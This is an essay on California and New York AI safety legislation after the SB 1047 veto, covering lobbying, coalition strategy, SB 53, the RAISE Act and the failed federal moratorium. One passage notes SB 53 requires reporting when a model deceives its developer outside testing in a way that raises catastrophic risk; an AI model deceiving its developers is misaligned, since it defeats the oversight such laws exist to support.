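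## The veto and the arguments over what allies to seek

After the legislature passed SB 1047, its supporters and opponents had only Governor Newsom left to persuade. He had until the end of September to decide, and vetoed the bill on Sunday the 29th.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose the models it covered. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. He also thought the rules should depend on how an AI system was used, such as whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how models' abilities and risks were developing.

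Newsom did not adopt all of the opponents' arguments. OpenAI and the House Democrats wanted to leave the subject to the federal government, but he wrote that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress failed to act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

The same day, he announced that Fei-Fei Li would help lead an effort to design better rules, along with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) also lists the AI bills he had signed that month, 17 by his count. One of them, SB 896, required the state's emergency services office to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties.

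Few supporters believed what Newsom had written about smaller models. In his statement *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the text. Scott Alexander, who told the supporters' side in his blog, Astral Codex Ten, doubted that anyone opposed SB 1047 for regulating too few small models. According to the law firm Covington & Burling, Newsom had sounded worried on September 17 about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", which covering smaller models would have made worse.

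The veto message is more consistent if Newsom wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Someone with that view might want strict rules for a small model that helps run a power grid and none for a large one that answers customers' questions, so SB 1047 would seem both too broad and too narrow. But, as Alexander pointed out, nobody could expect terrorists to comply with rules about uses.

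Newsom's other decisions that month fit this principle only partly. He signed a bill on how health insurers use AI to decide what care to cover. But he vetoed two other bills about particular uses, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. One would have kept state agencies from using automated decision tools until the state had written a standard for buying them, and the other would have restricted government contracts with call centers that replaced workers with AI. He also vetoed, for the second year in a row, a Teamsters-backed bill to require human operators in heavy self-driving trucks.

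In his message on the truck bill, Newsom said he had offered amendments that the bill's backers did not accept. Wiener described no such offer on SB 1047. A governor may have good reasons to stay out of negotiations, but if Newsom wanted a more comprehensive bill, he had more than half a year to ask for it.

### Who reached the governor

Newsom spoke openly about being lobbied. He told an interviewer that he had stood backstage at an AI conference while two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign the bill. With a bill like this one, he said, "it depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He may have been half joking, and he didn't name the callers.

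White and Korte's (2024) Politico article, *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, is the most detailed account of the opponents' campaign. They reported that the bill's opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some with principals who had ties to Newsom. They also found that Lofgren, besides writing to Newsom and Speaker Rivas, personally urged other lawmakers to reject the bill before a key vote. Andreessen Horowitz's hiring of Jason Kinney is also documented, but there is no documentation of what he said to the governor.

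The evidence that Ron Conway influenced the veto is mostly circumstantial. White and Korte named him among the investors who fought the bill and noted that he had supported both Newsom and Wiener. He was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Alexander, who relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, put Conway's contribution at $200,000 and said that he had also helped organize the industry against the recall. Transformer wrote, without naming a source, that Conway had seemingly threatened to ruin Wiener's career. These accounts establish that Newsom had reason to be grateful to Conway and that Conway wanted a veto, but they do not describe a conversation between the two men about the bill.

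The evidence about Pelosi is similar. She was close to Newsom, had publicly opposed the bill and praised him less than an hour after the veto. She may have known it was coming, or her staff may just have had a statement ready. Lofgren's statement that day also resembled the governor's. House Science Committee Democrats quoted her as saying that any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data", while Newsom asked for "empirical evidence and science". But politicians of all kinds use such phrases, so this is weak evidence that he got the idea from her.

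The bill's supporters also reached Newsom. KQED reported heavy lobbying by industry insiders on both sides and by Hollywood. The artists who wrote to him included donors and friends. Their letters and the sponsors' phone campaign are better documented than anything Conway did, because the supporters wanted publicity, which Conway didn't need.

The official calendars described in Varian's *How corporate leaders and donors shaped Newsom's biggest policy pivots* cover only January to July 2025, so they can't show who called Newsom in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. They do show a call with Dario Amodei scheduled before Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower AI safety law, but his office would not confirm that every meeting on the calendars took place.

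His motives are even harder to establish. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who used to work for Wiener, told White and Korte that angering technology donors is frightening for anyone considering a run for president. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, pointed instead to the budget, which could worry even a governor who owed no one a favor. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy residents, and the technology industry's booms and busts had recently taken the state from a huge surplus to a deficit.

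### Why the longer list of supporters lost

More of the public supported the bill than opposed it. Fortune cited a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 percent of voters nationally supported it. The wording of such polls matters so much that a better test was a survey of Californians whose questions people on both sides had agreed on. Alexander reported that 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans.

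Newsom could ignore that support with little political risk. Most voters would never hear of the veto, and he couldn't run for governor again. But the investors had followed every amendment and would remember what he did, and he would need large donors early if he ran for president. The largest organizations supporting the bill also needed his help on other matters, such as the actors' union's replica bills, and were unlikely to break with him over this one. More endorsements from unions or actors would not have changed any of this.

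Alexander attributed the defeat to inexperience. He wrote that the investors had been building political influence for decades, longer than the AI safety movement had existed. This is plausible for the safety groups, but it doesn't fit the unions. California's labor federation and the Teamsters had been influential in Sacramento for generations, and they lost the truck bill twice. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's leader, told the Los Angeles Times that Newsom was "enamored" with technology. After one of the truck vetoes, Ro Khanna complained in a 404 Media article about big donors influencing such decisions, though he later asked for a veto of SB 1047.

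The industry did not always win. In 2024 Newsom signed a law limiting "addictive feeds" for children over the objections of NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two of the groups that had asked him to veto SB 1047. He seems to have been more willing to protect a particular group of people, such as children or performers, than to put general limits on how companies build and deploy technology. He was already inclined to do what SB 1047's opponents asked. He had been warning against overregulation since May, and he traced part of his interest in politics to a city rule that made him install a mop sink in his carpeted wine shop.

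This supports a limited version of the view that the bill failed on its merits. Newsom probably did believe that it might harm an industry his state depended on, whether or not he was right. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* describes a party celebrating the veto, where the filmmaker met many founders who were sincerely worried about open-source software. The filmmaker also interviewed Leonard Tang, who wanted rules for applications instead of models, and Gabriel Weil, who thought the bill too weak and wanted developers to be liable even when they had been careful. These were serious objections, though Weil's was a reason to pass a stronger law.

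The more extreme predictions of economic harm are easier to test. Alexander found that after the veto, shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about half a percent on average, the same as the Nasdaq. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law the day before, so share prices should already have reflected about a third of the damage investors expected from it. If investors had thought the law would cut a company's value by 15 percent, its shares should have risen by about 5 percent after the veto.

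The result is good evidence that investors did not expect SB 1047 to devastate the largest companies. It is weaker evidence about start-ups, which have no public share price. Alexander replied that harm to start-ups would also have hurt Nvidia, which sells them chips, but the loss of some small customers might be too slight to notice in Nvidia's share price. Share prices also can't show whether the bill would have made anyone safer.

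Commentators also disagreed about whether Newsom meant to regulate AI at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, looked for people who took the veto message at face value and found only Dean Ball, who at least believed that Newsom wanted more regulation in future. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, which suggests that Ball was right about this. The signing fits less well with Alexander's prediction that nothing would get regulated.

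### Labor and the left

After the veto, AI safety advocates argued about whom to work with next. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front". The front would push for one large bill combining SB 1047 with measures on jobs, actors' rights, disinformation and other present harms.

The argument for doing so depends on the assumption that the industry will fight any binding rule, however modest, so keeping a bill narrow gains little. It also depends on the assumption that more voters distrust technology companies than worry about engineered pandemics. If both are true, safety advocates should accept partners who want regulation for different reasons, and give them something in return.

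Alexander cautiously favored an alliance between safety advocates and the left. He had once assumed that the left would never accept one, because many socialists thought warnings about AI were a way of advertising it. The campaign for SB 1047 had shown them that safety advocates were willing to oppose large companies. The socialist magazine Jacobin sided with the advocates in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), which blamed the veto on an industry pressure campaign.

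The Jacobin article Alexander quoted is weaker evidence of a change on the left than it first appears, because Garrison Lovely, who wrote it, is himself an effective altruist, as Alexander acknowledged. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, is a better example. He had dismissed much of the talk about AI as hype, but changed his mind after using the technology and came to worry that it could help people engineer viruses.

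Ball thought the alliance would be a mistake. The day after the veto, he warned in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause". In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he argued that the unions and campaigners against disinformation would want rules for every use of AI. He thought such rules would produce endless paperwork, and cited an order by Newsom that required would-be state contractors to document their uses of generative AI. Even a narrow-sounding term like "critical infrastructure" can in practice include casinos and ballparks.

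Mowshowitz disagreed with Ball about SB 1047 but agreed with him about this. He thought that a long list of rules about uses would burden nearly everyone trying to do something useful with AI and still leave companies free to build a catastrophically dangerous model. For safety advocates, that is a more serious problem than looking left-wing, because they could see a large bill pass and get little of what they wanted.

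Events in 2024 are evidence against Ball's suggestion that the alliance might be "the path of least resistance". That year's bill against discrimination by automated systems was much closer to what a popular front would want. Nearly 100 companies opposed it, including Pfizer, the health insurer Blue Shield and the dating app Bumble, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. The bill never reached the governor, whereas SB 1047 did, partly because it imposed no requirements on most businesses. Labor's losses on trucks and call centers also suggest that unions could not have secured Newsom's signature. A better reason to work with unions was that they would still be in Sacramento under the next governor.

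### Conservatives

Republicans were the more obvious partners for anyone who thought a national law was necessary. They controlled the House of Representatives, and a state law might not survive a hostile Congress. An appeal to them would assume that fear of an AI-assisted attack isn't partisan, and that conservatives who dislike most business regulation make exceptions for national security. The survey with the agreed wording gave this some support, since Republican voters in California also favored SB 1047.

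Musk was the supporters' best example. His endorsement excited Alexander more than any other. Musk had called Wiener an "utter scumbag" before backing his bill, which showed that people could agree on AI despite deep hostility on other subjects. But Musk's support did not win over most Republican legislators.

Some conservatives described the bill as a threat to free speech. NewsBusters' *California's Gavin Newsom Makes SHOCK Decision on Google-Favoring AI Bill* (2024) called it a "sweeping Big Tech censorship bill". The site argued that liability would push the industry from open models toward closed ones like Google's, which it considered censorious. SB 1047 did not regulate speech, but a campaign for more Republican votes would have had to overcome that suspicion, probably by protecting open models more explicitly and staying away from bills on disinformation. Such a campaign could hardly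 have joined Wiblin's popular front at the same time.

Conservatives might also have supported state AI laws for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. When the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on such laws, the Republicans who had objected to it talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights, as The Markup reported in *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). In California in 2024, the bill's supporters had little reason to give anything up for conservatives' help, since Democrats could pass the bill without it and the governor who vetoed the bill was a Democrat.

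### A technical, nonpartisan case

Safety advocates could instead have avoided choosing a side. This approach works only if politicians of any party will support inexpensive precautions against disaster when experts vouch for them and nobody turns them into a partisan fight. Advocates would give up the people and money that unions or party organizations can offer, and would rely on evidence instead.

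Kohler and Klaus (2024) made similar suggestions in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, whose president had just joined Newsom's group of experts. They wanted opponents to specify how severe, likely and imminent they expect the harms to be, and proponents to specify how far they would restrict the building and use of models. They also wanted legislation to keep SB 1047's approach of letting companies manage their own risks while requiring them to show how they do so.

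Their most useful suggestion was about liability. They argued that because existing law already required developers to take reasonable care, legislators should spend less time on whether to impose a duty and more on what that duty requires in practice. Independent audits could help answer that question. This approach would have settled some of the summer's worst arguments, but not the investors' basic objection to holding model developers liable.

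In *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, Leicht doubted that safety advocates could still work quietly. Before 2024, he wrote, they could present safety rules as common sense, which may have helped them win over British and German conservatives and some Republican senators. Now any politician who proposed such rules would expect a fight. In his view, advocates faced all the disadvantages of a polarized debate without having gained a law. He expected their opponents, who had been slow to organize against SB 1047, to organize faster next time.

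He also expected the veto to do damage abroad. Politicians elsewhere could argue that if even California found such a law too risky for its economy, poorer places could not risk one. They might also doubt that California would help enforce their own rules against companies based there. Opponents could now quote Newsom against any law that used computing power to decide which models to cover. Advocates often argue that computing power is an imperfect measure but the best anyone has. As Leicht pointed out, this won't persuade opponents who would be happy with no law at all.

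Leicht was right about the new opposition, and the debate had polarized safety advocates and much of the industry. But the Democratic votes against the bill and its Republican support in the polls show that the debate had not yet polarized the two parties the way abortion or gun control does. After 2024, making a technical case could no longer avoid conflict, though it might still have kept the conflict from becoming partisan.

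Newsom had given that approach an opening by asking for evidence and appointing experts to supply it. The bill's sponsors distrusted his choice of experts. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told White and Korte that it was ironic to put Li, an outspoken opponent of the bill, in charge of designing safeguards. Li replied that it would be ironic to design them without the people building AI, and that leaders of the largest companies had the same conflict of interest and more influence.

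### A bargain with the companies

Ball recommended dividing SB 1047 into smaller bills and looking for agreement on each. Audits, whistleblower protections and transparency could be debated separately. He rejected the supporters' description of the bill as "light touch" because it combined all of these with new liability rules, identity checks on large cloud customers and a public computing project. He thought the identity checks alone could have been a major bill, and hardly anyone had discussed them.

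This could succeed only if at least some opponents objected to the terms of SB 1047 and not to regulation itself. Anthropic plainly did. It said in July what it wanted, got roughly half of it in August and became mildly favorable. In *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, the filmmaker wrote that employees worried about safety wanted Anthropic to support the bill, while Amazon, one of its investors, disliked the identity checks. His account suggests that even mild support took some negotiation inside the company. Dropping the checks might have won a warmer endorsement without doing much harm to the bill's main purpose.

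Alexander doubted that many other companies would respond to concessions as Anthropic had. He argued that Wiener had already weakened the bill, and that the large companies had ignored the concessions and predicted ruin anyway. He approvingly quoted a socialist slogan, "That already was the compromise," and wanted Ball to name the opponents who would support a slightly weaker version.

His challenge was fair, but Wiener's amendments did not quite test whether bargaining could work, because Anthropic was the only large developer that had publicly promised anything in return for them. Google, Meta and OpenAI expected Newsom to veto the bill, so they could accept each change and keep asking him to do so. A bargain would have required them to commit themselves before the text changed, and they had no reason to do that.

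Some supporters thought fear of a worse bill might sway the industry. According to Alexander, a common theme after the veto was that SB 1047 had been the best deal the industry would ever get, and that people who disliked technology would write the next bill. The threat had some force, since both Ball and Mowshowitz expected broad rules on uses to be much more burdensome for business. But safety advocates would have had to be willing to help pass a bill that many of them thought would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

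## 2025: state laws and the fight over federal preemption

Wiener introduced a second AI bill, SB 53, on January 7, 2025. He started with the two least disputed parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, while Newsom's experts worked on their report. That spring, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's main budget bill. The ban was a form of federal preemption, in which national law overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject, and could have made SB 53 unenforceable. The Senate removed the ban on July 1. A week later, Wiener amended SB 53 to cover the safety practices of frontier developers.

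### From liability to disclosure

Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led Newsom's group, published its final report on June 17. They did not endorse a bill, but they recommended that developers disclose how they manage risks, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They drew a lesson from tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers also know more about their products than outsiders do, so the group wanted them to share what they know.

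The final text of SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of its duties applied only to companies that had trained a model above that threshold and had revenue above $500 million a year. These companies had to publish a framework explaining how they tested for catastrophic risks, what they did about them and how they protected unreleased models from theft. With each new model, they had to publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators had been involved. Every three months, they had to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they used internally.

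A smaller company that crossed the computing threshold had to publish only basic facts about its model, such as its release date and intended uses. All frontier developers had to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger.

None of this made a developer liable for a disaster or barred it from releasing a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have. Under SB 53, each company chose its own precautions and faced a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it failed to publish or follow them. A company could still weaken its precautions, but it had to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law mainly stopped companies from abandoning their safety promises quietly.

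SB 53 was close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024. It gave developers 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had requested, and omitted the identity checks on cloud customers, which Anthropic had opposed. Unlike Anthropic's proposal, it left liability for catastrophes to existing negligence law.

Wiener narrowed the bill again on September 5, a week before the Assembly vote. He dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. Whistleblower protection no longer covered contractors and applied only to employees whose jobs involved assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.

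The September text also required fewer incident reports. Developers had to report the theft of a frontier model only if it led to death or injury. This makes little sense in a law meant to gather evidence, because a theft that hurts nobody can still reveal a serious weakness. However, if a model deceived its developer outside a test in a way that increased catastrophic risk, the developer had to report it even if no harm followed.

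The text moved away from the experts' advice on audits and company size. They had stressed independent evaluation and cautioned against generic thresholds based on a developer's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models.

### Who changed sides

Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, a safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm as the third sponsor. *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the center's AI Safety Newsletter, called the bill a "weaker sequel." The sponsors themselves told legislators that the bill's duties were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily.

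Many of SB 1047's supporters also backed Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, including the state labor federation, the service employees' and ironworkers' unions, Indivisible and the Future of Life Institute. The California Democratic Party also endorsed it, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). That gave Democratic legislators a clearer signal than in 2024, when unions and members of Congress had urged them to take opposite sides. TechEquity, which had focused on a bill about automated discrimination in 2024, now supported SB 53.

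Child-safety groups were much more prominent than before. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parents Television and Media Council all supported SB 53. The council began as a project of the conservative activist Brent Bozell. His Media Research Center publishes NewsBusters, which had called SB 1047 a censorship bill.

Elon Musk, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women are not on the committee's list of supporters. The list may exaggerate the loss of Hollywood's support, because in 2024 the union and the artists also waited to back SB 1047 until it was on its way to the governor. Still, the campaign now had parents' organizations, whereas in 2024 it had relied on actors to reach the public.

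Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright, which it had not done for SB 1047. It told legislators that the bill would legally require practices that it and its main competitors already followed. It argued that without a law, developers might cut back on safety work and disclosure under competitive pressure. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

No other frontier developer registered a position with the committee, and neither did Andreessen Horowitz or Y Combinator. Trade associations made the industry's objections instead. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it. Google, Meta and OpenAI were therefore only formally neutral, since a company can leave unpopular arguments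 to its trade association.

The three groups thanked Wiener for his changes and asked for more. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, and they wanted the bill to state that developers were not responsible for models that others had substantially modified. They also complained that the bill ignored small developers of dangerous models, and quoted Newsom's experts in support. Newsom had made the same complaint about SB 1047, but these associations probably did not want the law to cover more companies.

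After the 2024 veto, commentators disagreed about whether concessions could end the industry's opposition. SB 53 suggests that large concessions could at least reduce it. Wiener gave up new liability, audits and most of the financial penalties, and in return got one developer's endorsement and a quieter campaign from the rest.

### The votes and the signature

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 to 7 on September 12. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) gives names but not parties. Matching the names to parties produces these totals, with the same index of likeness as before:

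| Final Assembly vote | Democrats: yes, no, not voting | Republicans: yes, no, not voting | Index of likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | 46, 7, 9 | 2, 9, 6 | 31 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | 55, 0, 5 | 4, 7, 9 | 36 |

The main change was among Democrats. Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia, who had voted against SB 1047, voted for SB 53. Jasmeet Bains did not vote, and the other three Democratic opponents had left the Assembly. Among Republicans, Diane Dixon switched from no to yes, while Josh Hoover voted no both times.

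The two parties were about as far apart as before. If members who did not vote count as withholding support, the index falls from 38 for SB 1047 to 28 for SB 53, because nearly every Democrat now voted yes while nine Republicans did not vote. All nine had voted on the bill just before SB 53, so they probably abstained deliberately. Replacing liability with disclosure reunited the Democrats but won few Republican votes.

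Even so, Republicans opposed SB 53 less strongly than they opposed an ordinary Democratic bill. In the same sitting, all 20 of them voted against SB 42, a campaign finance bill. They were more willing to regulate technology to protect children. AB 1043, which requires operating systems and app stores to tell apps a user's age range, passed 77 to 0.

The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May, with all ten Republicans in favor, but the bill then contained only the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. In September the Senate accepted the final version by 29 to 8, close to the 30-to-9 vote on SB 1047. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) gives the September count without names, but Democrats held 30 of the 40 seats, so most of the noes probably came from Republicans who had supported the earlier version.

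Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would let the industry keep innovating.

SB 53 gave Newsom the expert-informed policy he had asked for. It did much less to address his main written objection to SB 1047, because its main duties also applied only to the largest developers. The state's Department of Technology would suggest new definitions each year, but only the legislature could adopt them. The fact that he signed the bill therefore supports those who doubted that concern about small models was the real reason for the veto. SB 53 was also much easier for him to defend to the industry, because it created no new liability and was based on his own experts'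 report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with votes from both parties. Two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote the bill. It resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 did. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their models, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

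Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, took almost all the time the law gave her to decide. Technology companies lobbied against the bill, and she proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. Legislators resisted but agreed to amend the bill the following year, and she then signed it on December 19.

The agreed version used California's $500 million revenue threshold and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. But the legislators kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers would also have to describe their safeguards "in detail", while California required them to describe only their approach. New York would create an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, and would charge developers for the office's costs. The office resembled the regulator Wiener had dropped from SB 1047.

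OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the signed law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, but some in the industry still opposed it. A super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already named Bores as a target.

In both states, Democratic governors who were listening to the industry raised the decisive objections. Republicans did not have the votes to stop either bill, and safety advocates would have faced the same two governors even with more Republican support.

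### How the Senate removed the moratorium

Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* estimated that the ten-year ban, usually called the moratorium, would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then before state legislatures. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, led the effort to pass it, and his allies included Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was also a top priority for Microsoft and Meta. Supporters said companies could not compete with China while following 50 different sets of rules.

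The House passed its version of the budget bill in May by a single vote. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants for building internet networks, so states that regulated AI would risk losing money. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans objected both to the threat to the grants and to the loss of state AI laws they considered valuable.

One of these Republicans was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act the previous year to protect musicians' voices from AI imitation. In late June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws, but the deal lasted only about a day. Critics argued that the exemptions were too weak, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP's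 *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She meant that it would protect AI companies from lawsuits even more than Section 230 protects websites.

Blackburn then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey (a Massachusetts Democrat) and Susan Collins (a Maine Republican) on an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 at about 4:30 a.m., according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reported that the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill.

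Senators agreed much less than the vote total suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats, so four Republicans were enough to carry the amendment. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise and enough of her colleagues were clearly going to join her, the other Republicans had no reason to defend an unpopular provision. The vote shows that at least a few Republicans strongly opposed the moratorium, but not that all 52 who voted to remove it did.

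### Separate reasons for the same vote

The moratorium's opponents included legislators from every state, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, organized the governors' letter. For these officials the main issue was state authority. A governor could object to losing power over AI for ten years without having decided how to use that power. California did not apply the same principle to its own cities and counties. SB 53 barred them from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

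Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia opposed the moratorium because she wanted to protect state authority and feared the technology. She had voted for the House bill without noticing it, and later said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reported that she threatened to vote against the final bill unless the Senate removed the moratorium. Her threat mattered because the House had passed the bill by one vote.

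Members of both parties also cited children's safety as a reason to oppose the moratorium. Common Sense Media campaigned against it, and Blackburn had argued that it would undermine state laws on children's safety online. After the vote, Markey said that Congress would not "sell out our kids" to enrich "Big Tech billionaires", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said that states could act against robocalls and deepfakes and pass laws on self-driving vehicles.

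Unions including the AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped states from protecting workers. The Teamsters were still pushing for state laws requiring human operators in self-driving trucks. Musicians and actors wanted to keep laws like Tennessee's. These groups all had state laws to keep or bills they hoped to pass, so they could oppose the moratorium without agreeing about the future of AI.

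AI safety advocates had a more speculative interest, since no state had yet passed a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Dario Amodei argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so fast. The Alliance for Secure AI, a new nonprofit led by former Tea Party organizer Brendan Steinhauser, began a six-figure advertising campaign with different messages for conservatives and liberals. The separate messages show that its organizers did not expect one argument to persuade everyone.

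Cruz tried to make the fight partisan. Newser reported that he blamed the defeat on China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "transgender groups", among others. He did not mention the Republican governors and attorneys general who had opposed him. Opposition from Sanders and Greene made it hard to present the fight as partisan.

Venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted Congress to override state AI laws, also lost allies from the previous year. House Democrats such as Zoe Lofgren had preferred federal rules to SB 1047, but the moratorium included none, and House Democrats voted against the budget bill that contained it. They had many other reasons to oppose the bill, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on preemption.

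### The second attempt and Trump's order

After that defeat, a federal moratorium was "back in play" by September, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). In November, Trump called for a single national standard, and House Republican leaders looked for a way to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida objected again, as did most Democrats, and the leaders dropped the plan in early December.

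Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The department set up a task force for these lawsuits in January 2026. Under the order, states with onerous laws could also lose some federal internet funding, much as they could have under Cruz's version of the moratorium.

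An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade judges to block it. Lawyers who studied the RAISE Act saw two likely arguments. One was that a patchwork of state rules burdens trade between states. The other was that requiring companies to publish statements about their safety practices violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. The second would have applied less readily to SB 1047's duty of care. Wiener's turn to disclosure had made his law more acceptable to the industry but perhaps easier to challenge on free-speech grounds.

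Trump also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws but exempt state protections for children. Cruz had offered Blackburn a similar exemption in June. The moratorium's opponents had allied for different reasons, so the administration could try to satisfy some of them without giving anything to the rest. The order made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

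### Whether conservative populists wanted safety duties

The best evidence that some conservatives wanted to regulate frontier AI is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on September 29, the day Newsom signed SB 53. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and provide information about their models on request, and could not release a model without complying. The tests would cover dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile powers, and the department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress.

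The bill was much stricter than SB 53. A developer that broke the rules would owe at least $1 million a day, while SB 53 capped the penalty at $1 million per violation. In one respect the bill was also stricter than SB 1047, which let companies do their own testing before release. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licenses for developers of powerful models two years earlier, so Hawley was not just reacting to events in 2025.

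There is less evidence that other conservative populists agreed with Hawley. He and Blumenthal introduced the bill alone. A month later, three more senators, including Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, joined them in introducing a bill to ban AI companions for children. Hawley also worked with the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner on a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Blackburn talked mostly about children and musicians, and DeSantis about children, privacy and the cost of data centers.

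California's Republican legislators also gave their broadest support to laws that protected familiar kinds of victims, as Newsom had in 2024. All the Republicans in the Senate voted for whistleblower protections in May, and none in the Assembly opposed AB 1043, but most Republican legislators would not vote for SB 53 once it required companies to publish safety frameworks.

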